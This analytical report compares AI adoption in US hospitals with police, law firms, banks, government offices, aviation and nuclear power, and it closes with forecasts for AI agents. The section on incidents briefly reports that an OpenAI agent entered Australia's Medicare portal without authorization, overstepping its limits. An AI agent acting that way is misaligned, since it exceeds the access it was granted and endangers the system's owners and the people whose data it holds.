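Lubell's *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails* reports that health systems already use AI in their call centers and to contact patients. Some are considering going further in medical coding. *The AI pilot era is over for health systems*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes a leader at Parkview Health who is weighing agents "and even perhaps autonomous AI in the coding arena". An autonomous coder would choose billing codes without a person checking each chart, so the hospital would save on staff but have nobody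 to catch a false claim before it was submitted.

Agents face practical obstacles that scribes mostly avoided. An agent has to act inside the hospital's other systems, and Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs* reports that 74% of respondents to a Qventus survey named reliance on their EHR vendor as a barrier. In *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026), Aashima Gupta of Google Cloud warns that unpredictable costs and growing technical complexity could keep health systems from expanding their pilots. Google sells AI to these customers, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

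### Bots on both sides of an insurance form

In prior authorization, an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay for it. The work suits an agent because it's tedious and has many small steps. According to PHTI's April report, four large American insurers require approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes between them, but only 3% of those codes need it from all four, so staff first have to find out which rules apply. About 40% of prior authorization transactions are automated, and the rest go by phone, fax or other manual steps.

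Hospitals now use AI to draft the medical justification, fill in the form and write the appeal if the insurer refuses. Insurers use it to sort requests by complexity and help staff decide them. Several people at the institute's workshop had seen "bot wars", in which the two sides' software exchanges messages and multiplies the traffic for each request. One healthcare provider complained, "Bots don’t get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing."

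Each round of submission costs the insurer an estimated $40–50 and the provider $20–30, about $70 in total. About one request in ten is initially denied. If each of those is resubmitted once, 100 requests take 110 rounds and cost $7,700. If AI halves the cost of a round to $35 and the number of rounds stays the same, the total falls to $3,850. But if bots raise the average to 2.2 rounds per request, the savings disappear. At 2.5 rounds the total is $8,750, more than before, even though each side can truthfully report that its cost per round fell by half. The institute found no evidence so far that AI had lowered the average cost per claim once the cost of the AI was included.

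An AI agent that appealed every denial would get some patients care that they now go without. Patients in private Medicare plans, or their doctors, appeal only 12% of denials, and 82% of those appeals succeed. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the agent would win less often. It would also raise medical spending, one of the side effects that workshop participants worried about.

A better design would resolve problems with a request before anyone submits it. The software would check the insurer's rules during the visit and show the doctor, for example, that 18 sessions of physical therapy need more justification but 12 could be approved immediately. In a pilot with the Cleveland Clinic, the drug-benefit company Optum Rx reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. Those are the company's own figures, and they cover simple problems. From January 1,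 2027, a federal rule will require many insurers to let providers' software look up the requirements and receive decisions electronically. The rule doesn't make insurers agree on what counts as medically necessary, so the expensive disputes will remain.

### What technology chiefs refuse

Hospitals that use AI in disputes with insurers still mostly refuse to let it treat patients unsupervised. *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that leaders in a November 2025 survey considered unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes clinical settings. Of the respondents, 62.5% named misinterpretation of data as the top risk, 75% relied on people to validate AI's output, and only 12.5% said that fully autonomous AI had given their organization the most value. These percentages are all exact eighths, which suggests a tiny sample. Carta Healthcare, a healthcare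 technology vendor, released the results.

Larger systems also rule out some uses of AI, and in October 2026 the technology chiefs of Mass General Brigham and Reid Health were among those who described some of them (Bruce, 2026, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*). A technology leader interviewed for Deloitte's *Health systems look to scale AI beyond the pilot phase* rejected the use that radiologists had opposed in 2020, saying that a radiologist still has to confirm the result when AI finds an image normal. His principle was that "everything starts with a clinician and ends with a clinician". The same health system was looking at whether AI could reduce the number of specimens that pathologists need to evaluate, which is harder to reconcile with that principle.

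Hospital technology chiefs usually cite safety as their reason for refusing autonomous AI, and it's a reasonable one. But hospitals would also lose the legal protection of a doctor's signature. A chief who worried only about patients and one who worried only about lawsuits would refuse mostly the same tools. The autonomous eye exam is an exception, because the manufacturer accepts the liability and the second chief would have little reason to refuse it.

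Hospitals also drop AI tools for reasons unrelated to danger. According to Bruce, technology leaders are dropping some products that patients ignored, as well as those that Epic made redundant. The discarded tools include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and cameras for detecting falls at Renown, a Nevada health system. An agent that works with patients can therefore fail because they don't want to use it. Scribes, which work in the background, did not face this risk.

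The refusals may not last. Deepti Pandita, who oversees AI at UCI Health in California, told Qventus that the health system wrote its first AI rules in 2023 and is already restructuring them. The current rules keep a human in the loop, but Pandita said future rules may not, as autonomous AI advances.

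## Police, law firms, banks, government and aviation compared

Like American hospitals, police departments, law firms, banks and government offices have taken up AI before anyone had good evidence about its effects, and they too mostly keep a person between the AI and the final decision. This suggests that hospitals may not be a special case, even though few other institutions earn a fee for each visit and keep nearly all their records in one vendor's software. Airlines and nuclear power stations use AI in their offices but keep it away from the flight controls and the reactor.

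### Police reports

Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. The software transcribes body camera audio and drafts the narrative of the police report, which the officer edits and swears to. It's an AI scribe in almost every respect, and Axon also promised that it would reduce paperwork. Axon said in Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024) that trials had saved officers about an hour a day. The Associated Press (2024) described an Oklahoma City sergeant who let the software write the first draft of a report on a search for suspects, which would normally have taken the sergeant 30 to 45 minutes to write.

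Police got a randomized trial much sooner than hospitals did. In a testimonial, police in Fort Collins, Colorado, said the AI software Draft One had cut report-writing time by 82%, a figure based on officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former officer, distrusted the claim and worked with Matthew Barter, a police lieutenant in Manchester, New Hampshire, to test it. In *No Man’s Hand*, Adams and colleagues (2024) gave the software to some of the Manchester department's patrol officers and compared how long 755 reports took with and without it. They found no significant difference. The trial came out six months after Draft One's launch and 13 months before the first randomized trials of AI scribes.

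The officers lost the time they had saved on typing because they had to fix the drafts. According to Techdirt, they cut irrelevant material, corrected errors and added important facts the software had missed. Barter concluded that "It was just easier to type the report themselves". Yet most of the officers believed Draft One made them faster. This is worrying for hospitals, because much of the early evidence for AI scribes came from asking doctors how much time they had saved.

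Axon's own figures have the same weakness. On a marketing page, Axon (2025) claims, based on user surveys, that Draft One has been used for more than 100,000 reports and has saved 2.2 million minutes, or about 22 minutes per report. The same page cites a trial in which reports took 24.6 minutes by hand and the software cut this by 61%, or about 15 minutes. Saving 22 minutes would have eliminated nearly all the writing time in that trial. Reports may take longer elsewhere, as in Oklahoma City, but the page also lists a saving of 67% for Fort Collins, not the 82% in the testimonial.

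Two early customers stopped using Draft One because of what they measured. Manchester, the first police department to test it, dropped it in 2024. Anchorage, Alaska, ended a three-month trial without buying it. According to the digital rights group EFF, Anchorage's deputy chief said that the time officers spent reviewing reports had reduced the time saved. Clinics, by contrast, kept paying for mammography software for years after studies found no benefit. The difference may be that the police departments, unlike the clinics, weren't paid for each report, so they had no financial reason to keep a tool that didn't save time.

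The trial covered only one department and an early version of the product, and today's models write better drafts. According to the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, customers had complained that Draft One did worse with long interviews, car chases, traffic accidents and noisy scenes, and the tool has probably improved on some of these. But a better draft saves time only if the officer checks it less. The few later studies are no more favorable. Adams, in a summary that the ACLU published, cites a 2025 study of a different AI tool that added 18.5 minutes per incident.

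No American regulator had to approve Draft One. A police chief could buy it, often from the company that already stored the department's video, and a city council could refuse to fund it. Prosecutors had more power than either, because they decide which reports to rely on. In 2024, the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, told police that it wouldn't accept reports written with AI. Since January 2026, a California law has required departments to disclose AI-written reports and keep the first draft, so a defense lawyer can see what the officer changed. Hospitals can rarely offer patients a similar record of changes.

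### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers can open a chatbot before their firm buys one, so individual use may have run ahead of adoption by firms, the reverse of the hospital pattern. Most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work. Among summer associates, the law students firms try out for a few months, 96% used AI in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Both findings come from industry surveys cited by Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that builds citation-checking tools.

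They did this knowing that the tools made things up. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Products made for lawyers look up real documents before they answer and do better, but a 2025 article found that they still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Current versions are probably more accurate, since the testing was done in 2024.

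Law has a public count of AI errors, which medicine lacks. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 23, 2026, it held 2,334.

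Cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings may have peaked, but the fall may be smaller than it looks. In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert (2026) reports that Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and that he largely credits better AI for the decline. Of the 2,334 cases in his database, 1,390 are from 2026 and 944 are from earlier years. Since the database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 older cases during 2026. If late additions raise the third-quarter count by a quarter, it will reach 470 and pass the first quarter's current figure. The count also depends on how often judges mention hallucinations in their decisions.

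Most of these cases involve people without a lawyer. Of the 50 newest decisions in Charlotin's database in early May 2026, 28 concern people representing themselves, who mostly got a warning, and 18 concern lawyers. Courts ordered half of these lawyers to pay between $1,000 and $17,200. Three of the 18 had used products from established legal publishers. Large firms seem less exposed than solo practitioners, though a Stanford CIS analysis that sorted the filings by firm size had to guess at some of the sizes. It also found that the offending side was usually the plaintiff.

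Professionals who should have caught the errors sometimes passed them on. In May 2026, Georgia's supreme court threw out a trial court's order because of invented citations, and the penalties included a six-month suspension from appearing before the supreme court. The database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent cases.

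Lawyers didn't need approval in advance to use AI. Courts and bar associations told them that they remained responsible for their work, and one state's rules now require them to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties came after filing, and lawyers' use of AI grew along with the sanctions. Lawyers face one check that doctors don't, because opposing lawyers have good reason to look up their citations. Patients' charts get no such check, which is partly why we can count the court cases AI invents but not the symptoms it invents.

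AI's financial return for law firms is unclear, because firms that bill by the hour earn less when a task takes less time, unless they fill the hours with work for other clients. If money were the main reason for adopting AI, this should have slowed them down, but it apparently didn't.

### Banks that use agents but don't let them trade

Banks have had rules for testing models for longer than hospitals have. In 2011, American regulators issued guidance telling banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have each one checked by people who hadn't built it. The guidance grew out of the use of credit scores and trading models, and examiners could criticize a bank that ignored it. This came close to a duty to validate models locally, which hospitals have never had.

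Regulators have now loosened this regime and left AI agents out of it. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the agency that insures deposits in replacing the 2011 guidance, as announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it says that not following it "will not result in supervisory criticism". It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, though the regulators said they would soon ask for comments on both.

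For more than six months, national banks had model guidance that didn't cover the models they were most eager to try. On November 4 the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that covers generative AI and agents, all of which it calls "Super Intelligence", after a recent presidential order. The framework suggests that controls could get stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the software is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. This is a sensible way to sort risks. But according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework doesn't set expectations that banks must meet.

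Other supervisors are paying more attention. In September, state regulators, who oversee about 79% of American banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for AI inspections (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In October, six people familiar with the matter told Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*) that regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks. Neither effort requires banks to get approval before using AI.

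Britain has the best data on adoption over time. The share of financial firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). It reached 86% in the 2026 edition, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). The average rise since 2022 is 7 points a year, a little faster than the spread of predictive AI in American hospitals between 2023 and 2024. Estimates depend heavily on which firms respond. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a broader survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI. The Bank of England's survey reaches more large firms, which are more likely to use AI.

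In the 2026 survey, 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected an agent to execute trades within a year. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relays these figures from a *Financial Times* report. Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so the 2% is about two companies. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own either.

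A bank has good reasons to keep a trader in charge. Wharton business school researchers simulated trading programs that never communicated and found they could still end up manipulating prices together. A bad trade also loses the bank's own money immediately, whereas the harm from a bad clinical note comes later and falls mostly on the patient.

Outside trading, banks look a lot like hospitals. In the British survey, outside companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' assurances about safety.

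The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms around the world, along with AI vendors and regulators. It found that 52% of the firms were adopting agents, including 29% that were only running pilots and 23% that had gone further. Among traditional institutions, rather than financial technology startups, 45% were adopting them. Four of the five most common uses of AI were in the back office. AI had raised profits at 40% of firms and hadn't changed them at 43%. Large institutions should have been best at calculating the return, but 76% of them found AI's value difficult to measure, compared with 55% of all firms.

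### Government offices

Since a presidential order in December 2020, most American federal agencies have had to publish yearly lists of their uses of AI. At 11 agencies that congressional auditors examined, the lists grew from 571 uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI grew from 32 to 282. The lists give little indication of how much anyone uses the tools, because a chatbot for one office and software that screens travelers each count as one entry. The public lists also leave out most military and intelligence uses.

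The largest rollouts have been of general assistants. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial chatbots to about 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. By February 2026 it reported more than a million users, which would be roughly a third of those eligible. No hospital rolled out scribes that fast in two months, except perhaps the Cleveland Clinic, although the Pentagon's count may include people who logged in only once. Vendors' low prices made the decision easy. In August 2025 OpenAI had offered federal agencies ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, a larger version of the free pilots that startups give hospitals.

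The British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, who estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found that staff liked Copilot but found no good evidence that it made the department more productive. Manchester's police officers and users of AI scribes at UCLA also rated their tools more highly than the measured time savings would justify.

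US federal agencies mostly approve their own AI. White House rules from April 2025 gave them a year to start testing "high-impact" systems, those that affect people's rights, safety or benefits, before use. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement. An assistant that drafts emails doesn't normally count as high-impact, so it can reach a million people without the scrutiny that a system for ranking benefit claims should get. Pentagon policy from 2023, by contrast, calls for senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before anyone develops them and again before troops use them.

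Regulators have been slower to adopt AI than the companies they regulate. Of 130 financial authorities in the Cambridge survey, 48% were only exploring AI or had nothing to do with it, 33% were running pilots and 18% were scaling it up. About a quarter used no large general-purpose models, and 46% used no cloud computing, which most commercial AI depends on. They cited poor data and a lack of training, skilled staff and suitable technology as constraints. A faster tool would help these agencies but bring them no revenue, and a vendor they already use can't switch on a cloud product for an agency that has no cloud. The OCC seems to be further along. It used AI to help prepare its framework for examiners, and a person reviewed and approved the text.

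### Cockpits and reactors

Aviation regulators approve an airliner's critical systems before it carries passengers. Their standard, which AI can't easily meet, is that a failure that could bring down the airplane should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

Testing alone can't demonstrate that a system's failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. If a system fails at a rate of p per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in n hours is about e<sup>−pn</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, the maker needs about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand test rigs running day and night would take about 340 years.

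Regulators therefore examine how the maker developed the software. Engineers have to trace each requirement to the code that fulfills it and to a test that checks it. A neural network learns its behavior from examples, so engineers can't trace a requirement like "don't descend below this altitude" to particular lines of code. American and European regulators have published plans for approving machine learning, and both intend to begin with systems that assist pilots. Hospitals also began with assistive AI, but they didn't have to wait for a regulator to work out a method.

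Potential savings haven't been enough to change this. Flying with one pilot at the controls during the cruise would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights, and manufacturers have wanted it for years. In 2025 a study for the European regulator concluded that nobody could yet show it was as safe as having two. Pilots' unions had campaigned against the idea. As with radiologists, they had both jobs and safety as reasons to object, so we can't tell which mattered more to them.

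The same airlines are less cautious about AI that can't cause a crash. Air Canada didn't need an aviation regulator's approval to let a chatbot answer customers' questions. In 2022 the chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

Nuclear power stations show the same split. American regulators took about two years, from 2008 to 2010, to approve Duke Energy's digital replacement for the old electronics that shut down the reactors at its Oconee plant in South Carolina. The new system contained no AI. In late 2024 the Diablo Canyon plant in California announced a generative AI tool for searching its millions of pages of documents. The tool finds procedures for staff and doesn't control anything.

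### What the people doing the work say

Most of the evidence so far is about institutions, but *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) examines when individual professionals choose to use AI that their employers already offer. It draws on interviews with 16 American experts: six in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. Four things mattered in every field: the person's own experience and habits, what they believed about the tool, what could happen to them if it went wrong, and how it would affect others, such as patients and employers.

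Journalists, lawyers and public health staff used AI to search large collections of documents. Doctors rarely did, although reading a patient's history is the same kind of work. Public health staff could easily spot some mistakes, such as a spreadsheet formula that didn't work. Doctors doubted that the tools added anything and worried about malpractice. One medical interviewee wouldn't want to take instructions from AI while still being liable for the patient.

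Liability can't be the whole explanation, because lawyers face it too. A lawyer who misses a key document may lose the case, and one who pastes a client's secrets into a chatbot may breach a professional duty. Lawyers still used AI to search documents, partly because the work takes so many hours that clients notice the saving. The pattern reversed for adapting a message to its audience. Doctors used AI to simplify medical jargon, and public health staff used it to adjust their tone and style for different cultures, but neither of the lawyers mentioned doing anything similar. Yu and Talwalkar suggest that lawyers regard persuasion as the core of their job. Professionals seem to protect the part of the work that they think defines them and give the rest to AI, which would explain why doctors gave up typing so willingly.

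Sixteen interviews can suggest reasons but can't show how common they are, and the two lawyers can't represent a profession. Opinions also change fast. One lawyer said it was "a little shameful" even to use ChatGPT for legal work, but in 2026 most legal professionals used tools of that kind. Stated reluctance may therefore not predict what people will do a year later.

### Five factors

The table scores each sector on one typical AI product, because products within a sector can differ as much as an airline's chatbot and its flight controls. "Partly" marks weak or mixed cases, such as a bank's duty to test its own models.

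| Sector and product | Approval before use | Staff shortage | Visible financial return | Incumbent vendor | Professional reviews and bears blame | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, AI scribes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fast |
| Police, report drafting | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Uneven |
| Law firms, research and drafting | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Fast |
| Banks, supervised agents | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fast |
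| Government, chat assistants | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Fast |
| Airlines, AI flight controls | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very slow |
| Nuclear power, AI reactor protection | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Very slow |

The need for approval before use is the only factor that separates the slow cases from the others. Almost every sector has an incumbent vendor, even in the cockpit, so this can't explain the differences between sectors, though it may explain which product a buyer chooses. Staff shortages and a visible return both favor adoption in hospitals, but law firms moved quickly without a shortage and government offices without a return. The police had nearly everything that hospitals had except extra revenue, and two of the earliest customers dropped the tool when the time savings didn't appear. This mildly supports the view that money keeps a tool in use after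 the enthusiasm fades.

The sectors in the table don't differ in whether a professional reviews the output and takes the blame, because pilots and reactor operators do that too. Having such a person matters more within each sector. Banks use agents widely but keep people in charge of trades, and hospitals buy scribes but mostly refuse software that treats patients on its own. Comparisons within a sector are also better evidence than the table, since they hold the institution's culture, budget and lawyers constant. Airlines and nuclear plants adopted AI quickly for uses that nobody had to approve.

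Seven rows are too few to prove much. If none of the five factors had any effect, and each was a "Yes" in two rows picked at random, a given factor would exactly match the two slow rows one time in 21, and at least one of the five would do so about 22% of the time. Aviation and nuclear power are arguably one case, because regulators in both set out to prevent rare disasters that kill many people. Counting them as one leaves six rows and one slow case, which raises the chance of a perfect match by luck to about 60%.

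The scores are also judgments, and knowing the outcome might bias the person who assigns them. Societies require approval for the most dangerous things, so the table can't separate the effect of approval from the effect of danger. For example, an airline with no regulator might still refuse to let a neural network land a plane full of passengers.

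## Forecasts for AI agents in high-stakes sectors

Everyone who has tried to explain why hospitals bought AI early did so after the fact. AI agents are a fairer test of these explanations because most institutions have yet to decide what agents may do. All the explanations predict quick uptake of the agent hospitals seem keenest on, one that fills in insurers' approval forms. The forms wear staff out, faster approvals bring in money, Epic sells agents inside its record system, and no regulator has to approve these agents. Quick uptake there won't show which explanation is right, so the table also includes agents for which the predictions differ.

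| Agent | If staff relief matters most | If revenue matters most | If the lack of an approval rule matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in insurers' approval forms | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Searches finished charts for diagnoses to bill | Slow | Fast | Fast |
| Phones heart failure patients at home | Fast | Slow | Fast |
| Prescribes antibiotics for strep throat without a doctor | Fast | Slow | Slow |

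The phone calls would save nurses time, but a hospital can't bill for most of them, and it loses income from some repeat stays when the calls work. The antibiotic agent would save doctors an easy visit, but the hospital could lose the fee for that visit.

The vendor view mainly predicts which institutions will buy agents, rather than which kinds they will buy. Hospitals on Epic should adopt agents earlier than other hospitals, and they should choose agents that Epic offers over better ones that it doesn't. Skeptics expect institutions to buy all four agents long before staff use them much. Some people think danger slows adoption more than regulation does, so they expect slow uptake wherever an error could kill someone. That would include the phone calls, where an agent needs no regulatory approval but could miss a patient's warning signs.

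### Who forecasts agent adoption, and how well

Gartner, a research firm that sells technology advice to large organizations, publishes some of the most repeated forecasts. It expects a third of business software to include agents by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024, and expects agents to make 15% of daily work decisions, according to ClawBeat's *Agentic AI* (2026). It also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026).

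Gartner's forecasts of growth and of cancellations could both come true, since companies can cancel many projects while starting more. Its clients pay for advice because they fear both missing out and wasting money, so it has a commercial reason to make both kinds of forecast. Outsiders would struggle to check these forecasts because nobody counts daily work decisions or keeps a public list of agent projects. The software forecast counts features that vendors ship, whether or not anyone buys or uses them.

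Gartner forecasts that by 2028, 70% of companies will abandon agents that a vendor's own engineers built for them, because costs will rise and the companies won't be able to develop the system after the contract ends (Компьютерное Обозрение's *Gartner* (2026)). The Cleveland Clinic also relied on vendor help for its scribe rollout, though more for training than for engineering.

The leaders of AI companies also sell the products they make forecasts about. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, along with Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Only one of the five forecasts it has settled came true. The site picks the most publicized predictions, which are probably more extreme than typical forecasts. But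 Hinton's is one of the few famous forecasts about AI in hospitals, and it failed even though software got much better at reading scans.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after scoring 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too low, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. What they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The result fits Todd's early 2025 argument that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but Todd also published several forecasts that were much too slow.

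Nearly all of Todd's scoring concerns what AI can do, such as its results on mathematics and programming tests, or how much AI companies earn. It doesn't cover adoption inside hospitals, police forces or banks. The closest measure is the share of American work that AI assists. Most forecasters expected this to be 4% at the end of 2025, and it was 5.7%.

That question comes from a panel of 339 experts described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, is a coauthor. The share was already about 4.1% in November 2024, so a forecast of 4% a year later amounted to no growth. The panel's median is 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. If the share keeps growing by the same proportion as in 2025, it will be about 11% at the end of 2027. If it keeps adding the same number of percentage points, it will be about 9%. Todd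 expects 12%. A small play-money market, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, gave a 52% chance that it would stay under 10%. These numbers are weak evidence about agents, since they also count uses like a nurse asking a chatbot one question.

Forecasters have sometimes predicted AI progress accurately a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on a hard mathematics test, and the actual result was 40.7%. They did worse on OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate a computer, a skill agents need. They expected 60%, but the best result was 72.6%.

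Forecasters can expect AI to become much more capable without expecting large effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, expert forecasters and the public all predicted substantial AI progress by 2030, but they expected economic growth of 2.5% a year, only a little above the usual forecasts.

Buyers' short-term plans have predicted purchases better than any of these. American hospitals, for example, slightly exceeded their 2024 plans for generative AI. Plans are less useful three years ahead, because the product a hospital will buy may not exist yet.

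### Whether incidents, insurers or lawsuits will slow agents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, without authorization. The public learned of it in September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The government first talked of possible laws from 2027 (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). In November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a duty to report breaches (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). It also plans "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare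 breach*, 2026).

The agent belonged to an AI company, and no Australian hospital had bought it. The reporting duty and the regulator target companies like OpenAI, so a clinic that wants an agent to handle its insurance forms may notice little difference.

The breach could still slow purchases indirectly. An agent that fills in forms on an insurer's website logs in and clicks like a person, so it is hard to distinguish from an intruder's software. If insurers and governments respond to breaches by blocking automated logins, many hospital agents will stop working. The federal rule on electronic requests, which starts in January 2027, will give American hospitals a partial way around such blocks. It's too early to see an effect on purchases in either country.

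Insurers' payment cuts may speed up the adoption of some AI agents. In a PwC survey, nearly 70% of health plans ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three causes of rising costs for 2027, according to Olsen (2026), in *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*. If insurers respond by paying less for visits billed at a higher level, AI scribes would bring providers less revenue, but agents that appeal the cuts would bring them more.

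Suppose an insurer pays for all 12 of the illustrative doctor's upgraded visits at the lower level, so the practice receives $40.42 less for each, and 60% of appeals succeed. An appeal then recovers about $24 on average. If a clerk's time costs $25 per appeal, the practice loses money by appealing, so it accepts the cuts. If an AI agent can file an appeal for $5, the practice gains about $19 per visit, or $231 a month per doctor. The insurer can respond with its own software, and then both sides pay for more messages.

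US Medicare doesn't seem to be in a hurry to discourage any of this. Mehmet Oz, who heads the agency that runs the program, said in September that AI would "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs at first, but that later savings would justify the increase (Hughes (2026), *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). Hospitals, meanwhile, say they're losing the billing war with insurers. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*, contrasts that complaint with the insurers' figures for added costs.

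Lawsuits will probably limit what agents are allowed to do more than whether institutions buy them. A doctor who signs a scribe's draft takes most of the blame for it. If an agent cancels the wrong operation by itself, no doctor has signed anything, and the patient will sue the hospital and the vendor. Hospital lawyers can avoid most of that risk by requiring a person to click "approve", which takes little time until there are many approvals.

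Earlier tools mostly stayed in use despite their failures. Clinics kept mammography software after large studies found no benefit, and hospitals kept using Epic's sepsis model after a validation study found that it performed poorly. Lawyers' use of AI grew even as sanctions for citing invented cases increased. The tools that people did abandon, such as the AI stethoscope and Manchester's report-writing software, had slowed down their own users.

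Failures have had more effect when regulators could withdraw permission. In October 2023 a robotaxi from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. But the accident stopped only Cruise, and its competitor Waymo was by then giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week. Regulators also grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide in 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. Flight-control software that relied on a faulty sensor had contributed to both crashes. American airlines resumed passenger flights on the plane about 20 months later.

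Incidents change the purchase forecasts by a few percentage points at most, because most office agents need no permit that anyone could suspend and their users will rarely suffer from the agents' mistakes. Incidents have a larger effect on the forecasts for agents acting without review, because one widely reported death could set a hospital's policy for years.

### Forecasts for the end of 2027 and of 2029

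We estimated the probabilities in the next two tables from current adoption, buyers' plans and the record of earlier tools, using our own judgement rather than a statistical model.

"Purchase" means an institution has an agent in live operation, so pilots don't count except where noted in the table. "Routine use" means the agent does a substantial share of the work it could do. "No review" means its actions take effect without a person checking each one. Surveys come out late, so the first edition that covers the end of the year determines whether the forecast came true.

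According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the investor-written *State of AI Report* counts one of its own forecasts as a hit only if every condition in it is met, and last year it scored two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Lee also points out that its newest list of forecasts ends with "AGI 2027", meaning human-level AI next year, and gives no definition to grade it by.

| US medicine | Forecast | Data source | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
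|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | At least half of hospitals have an agent in live operation | American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey | 60% | 92% |
| Routine use | At least half of medical practices use agents for more than a quarter of their insurance approval requests | Medical Group Management Association polls | 15% | 50% |
| No review, office work | At least a quarter of hospitals let an agent send bills or insurance requests that nobody has checked | American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey | 25% | 65% |
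| No review, patient care | Medicare sets a national fee for AI that reads an X-ray, CT scan or mammogram with no doctor's report | Medicare's yearly physician fee rule | 3% | 12% |

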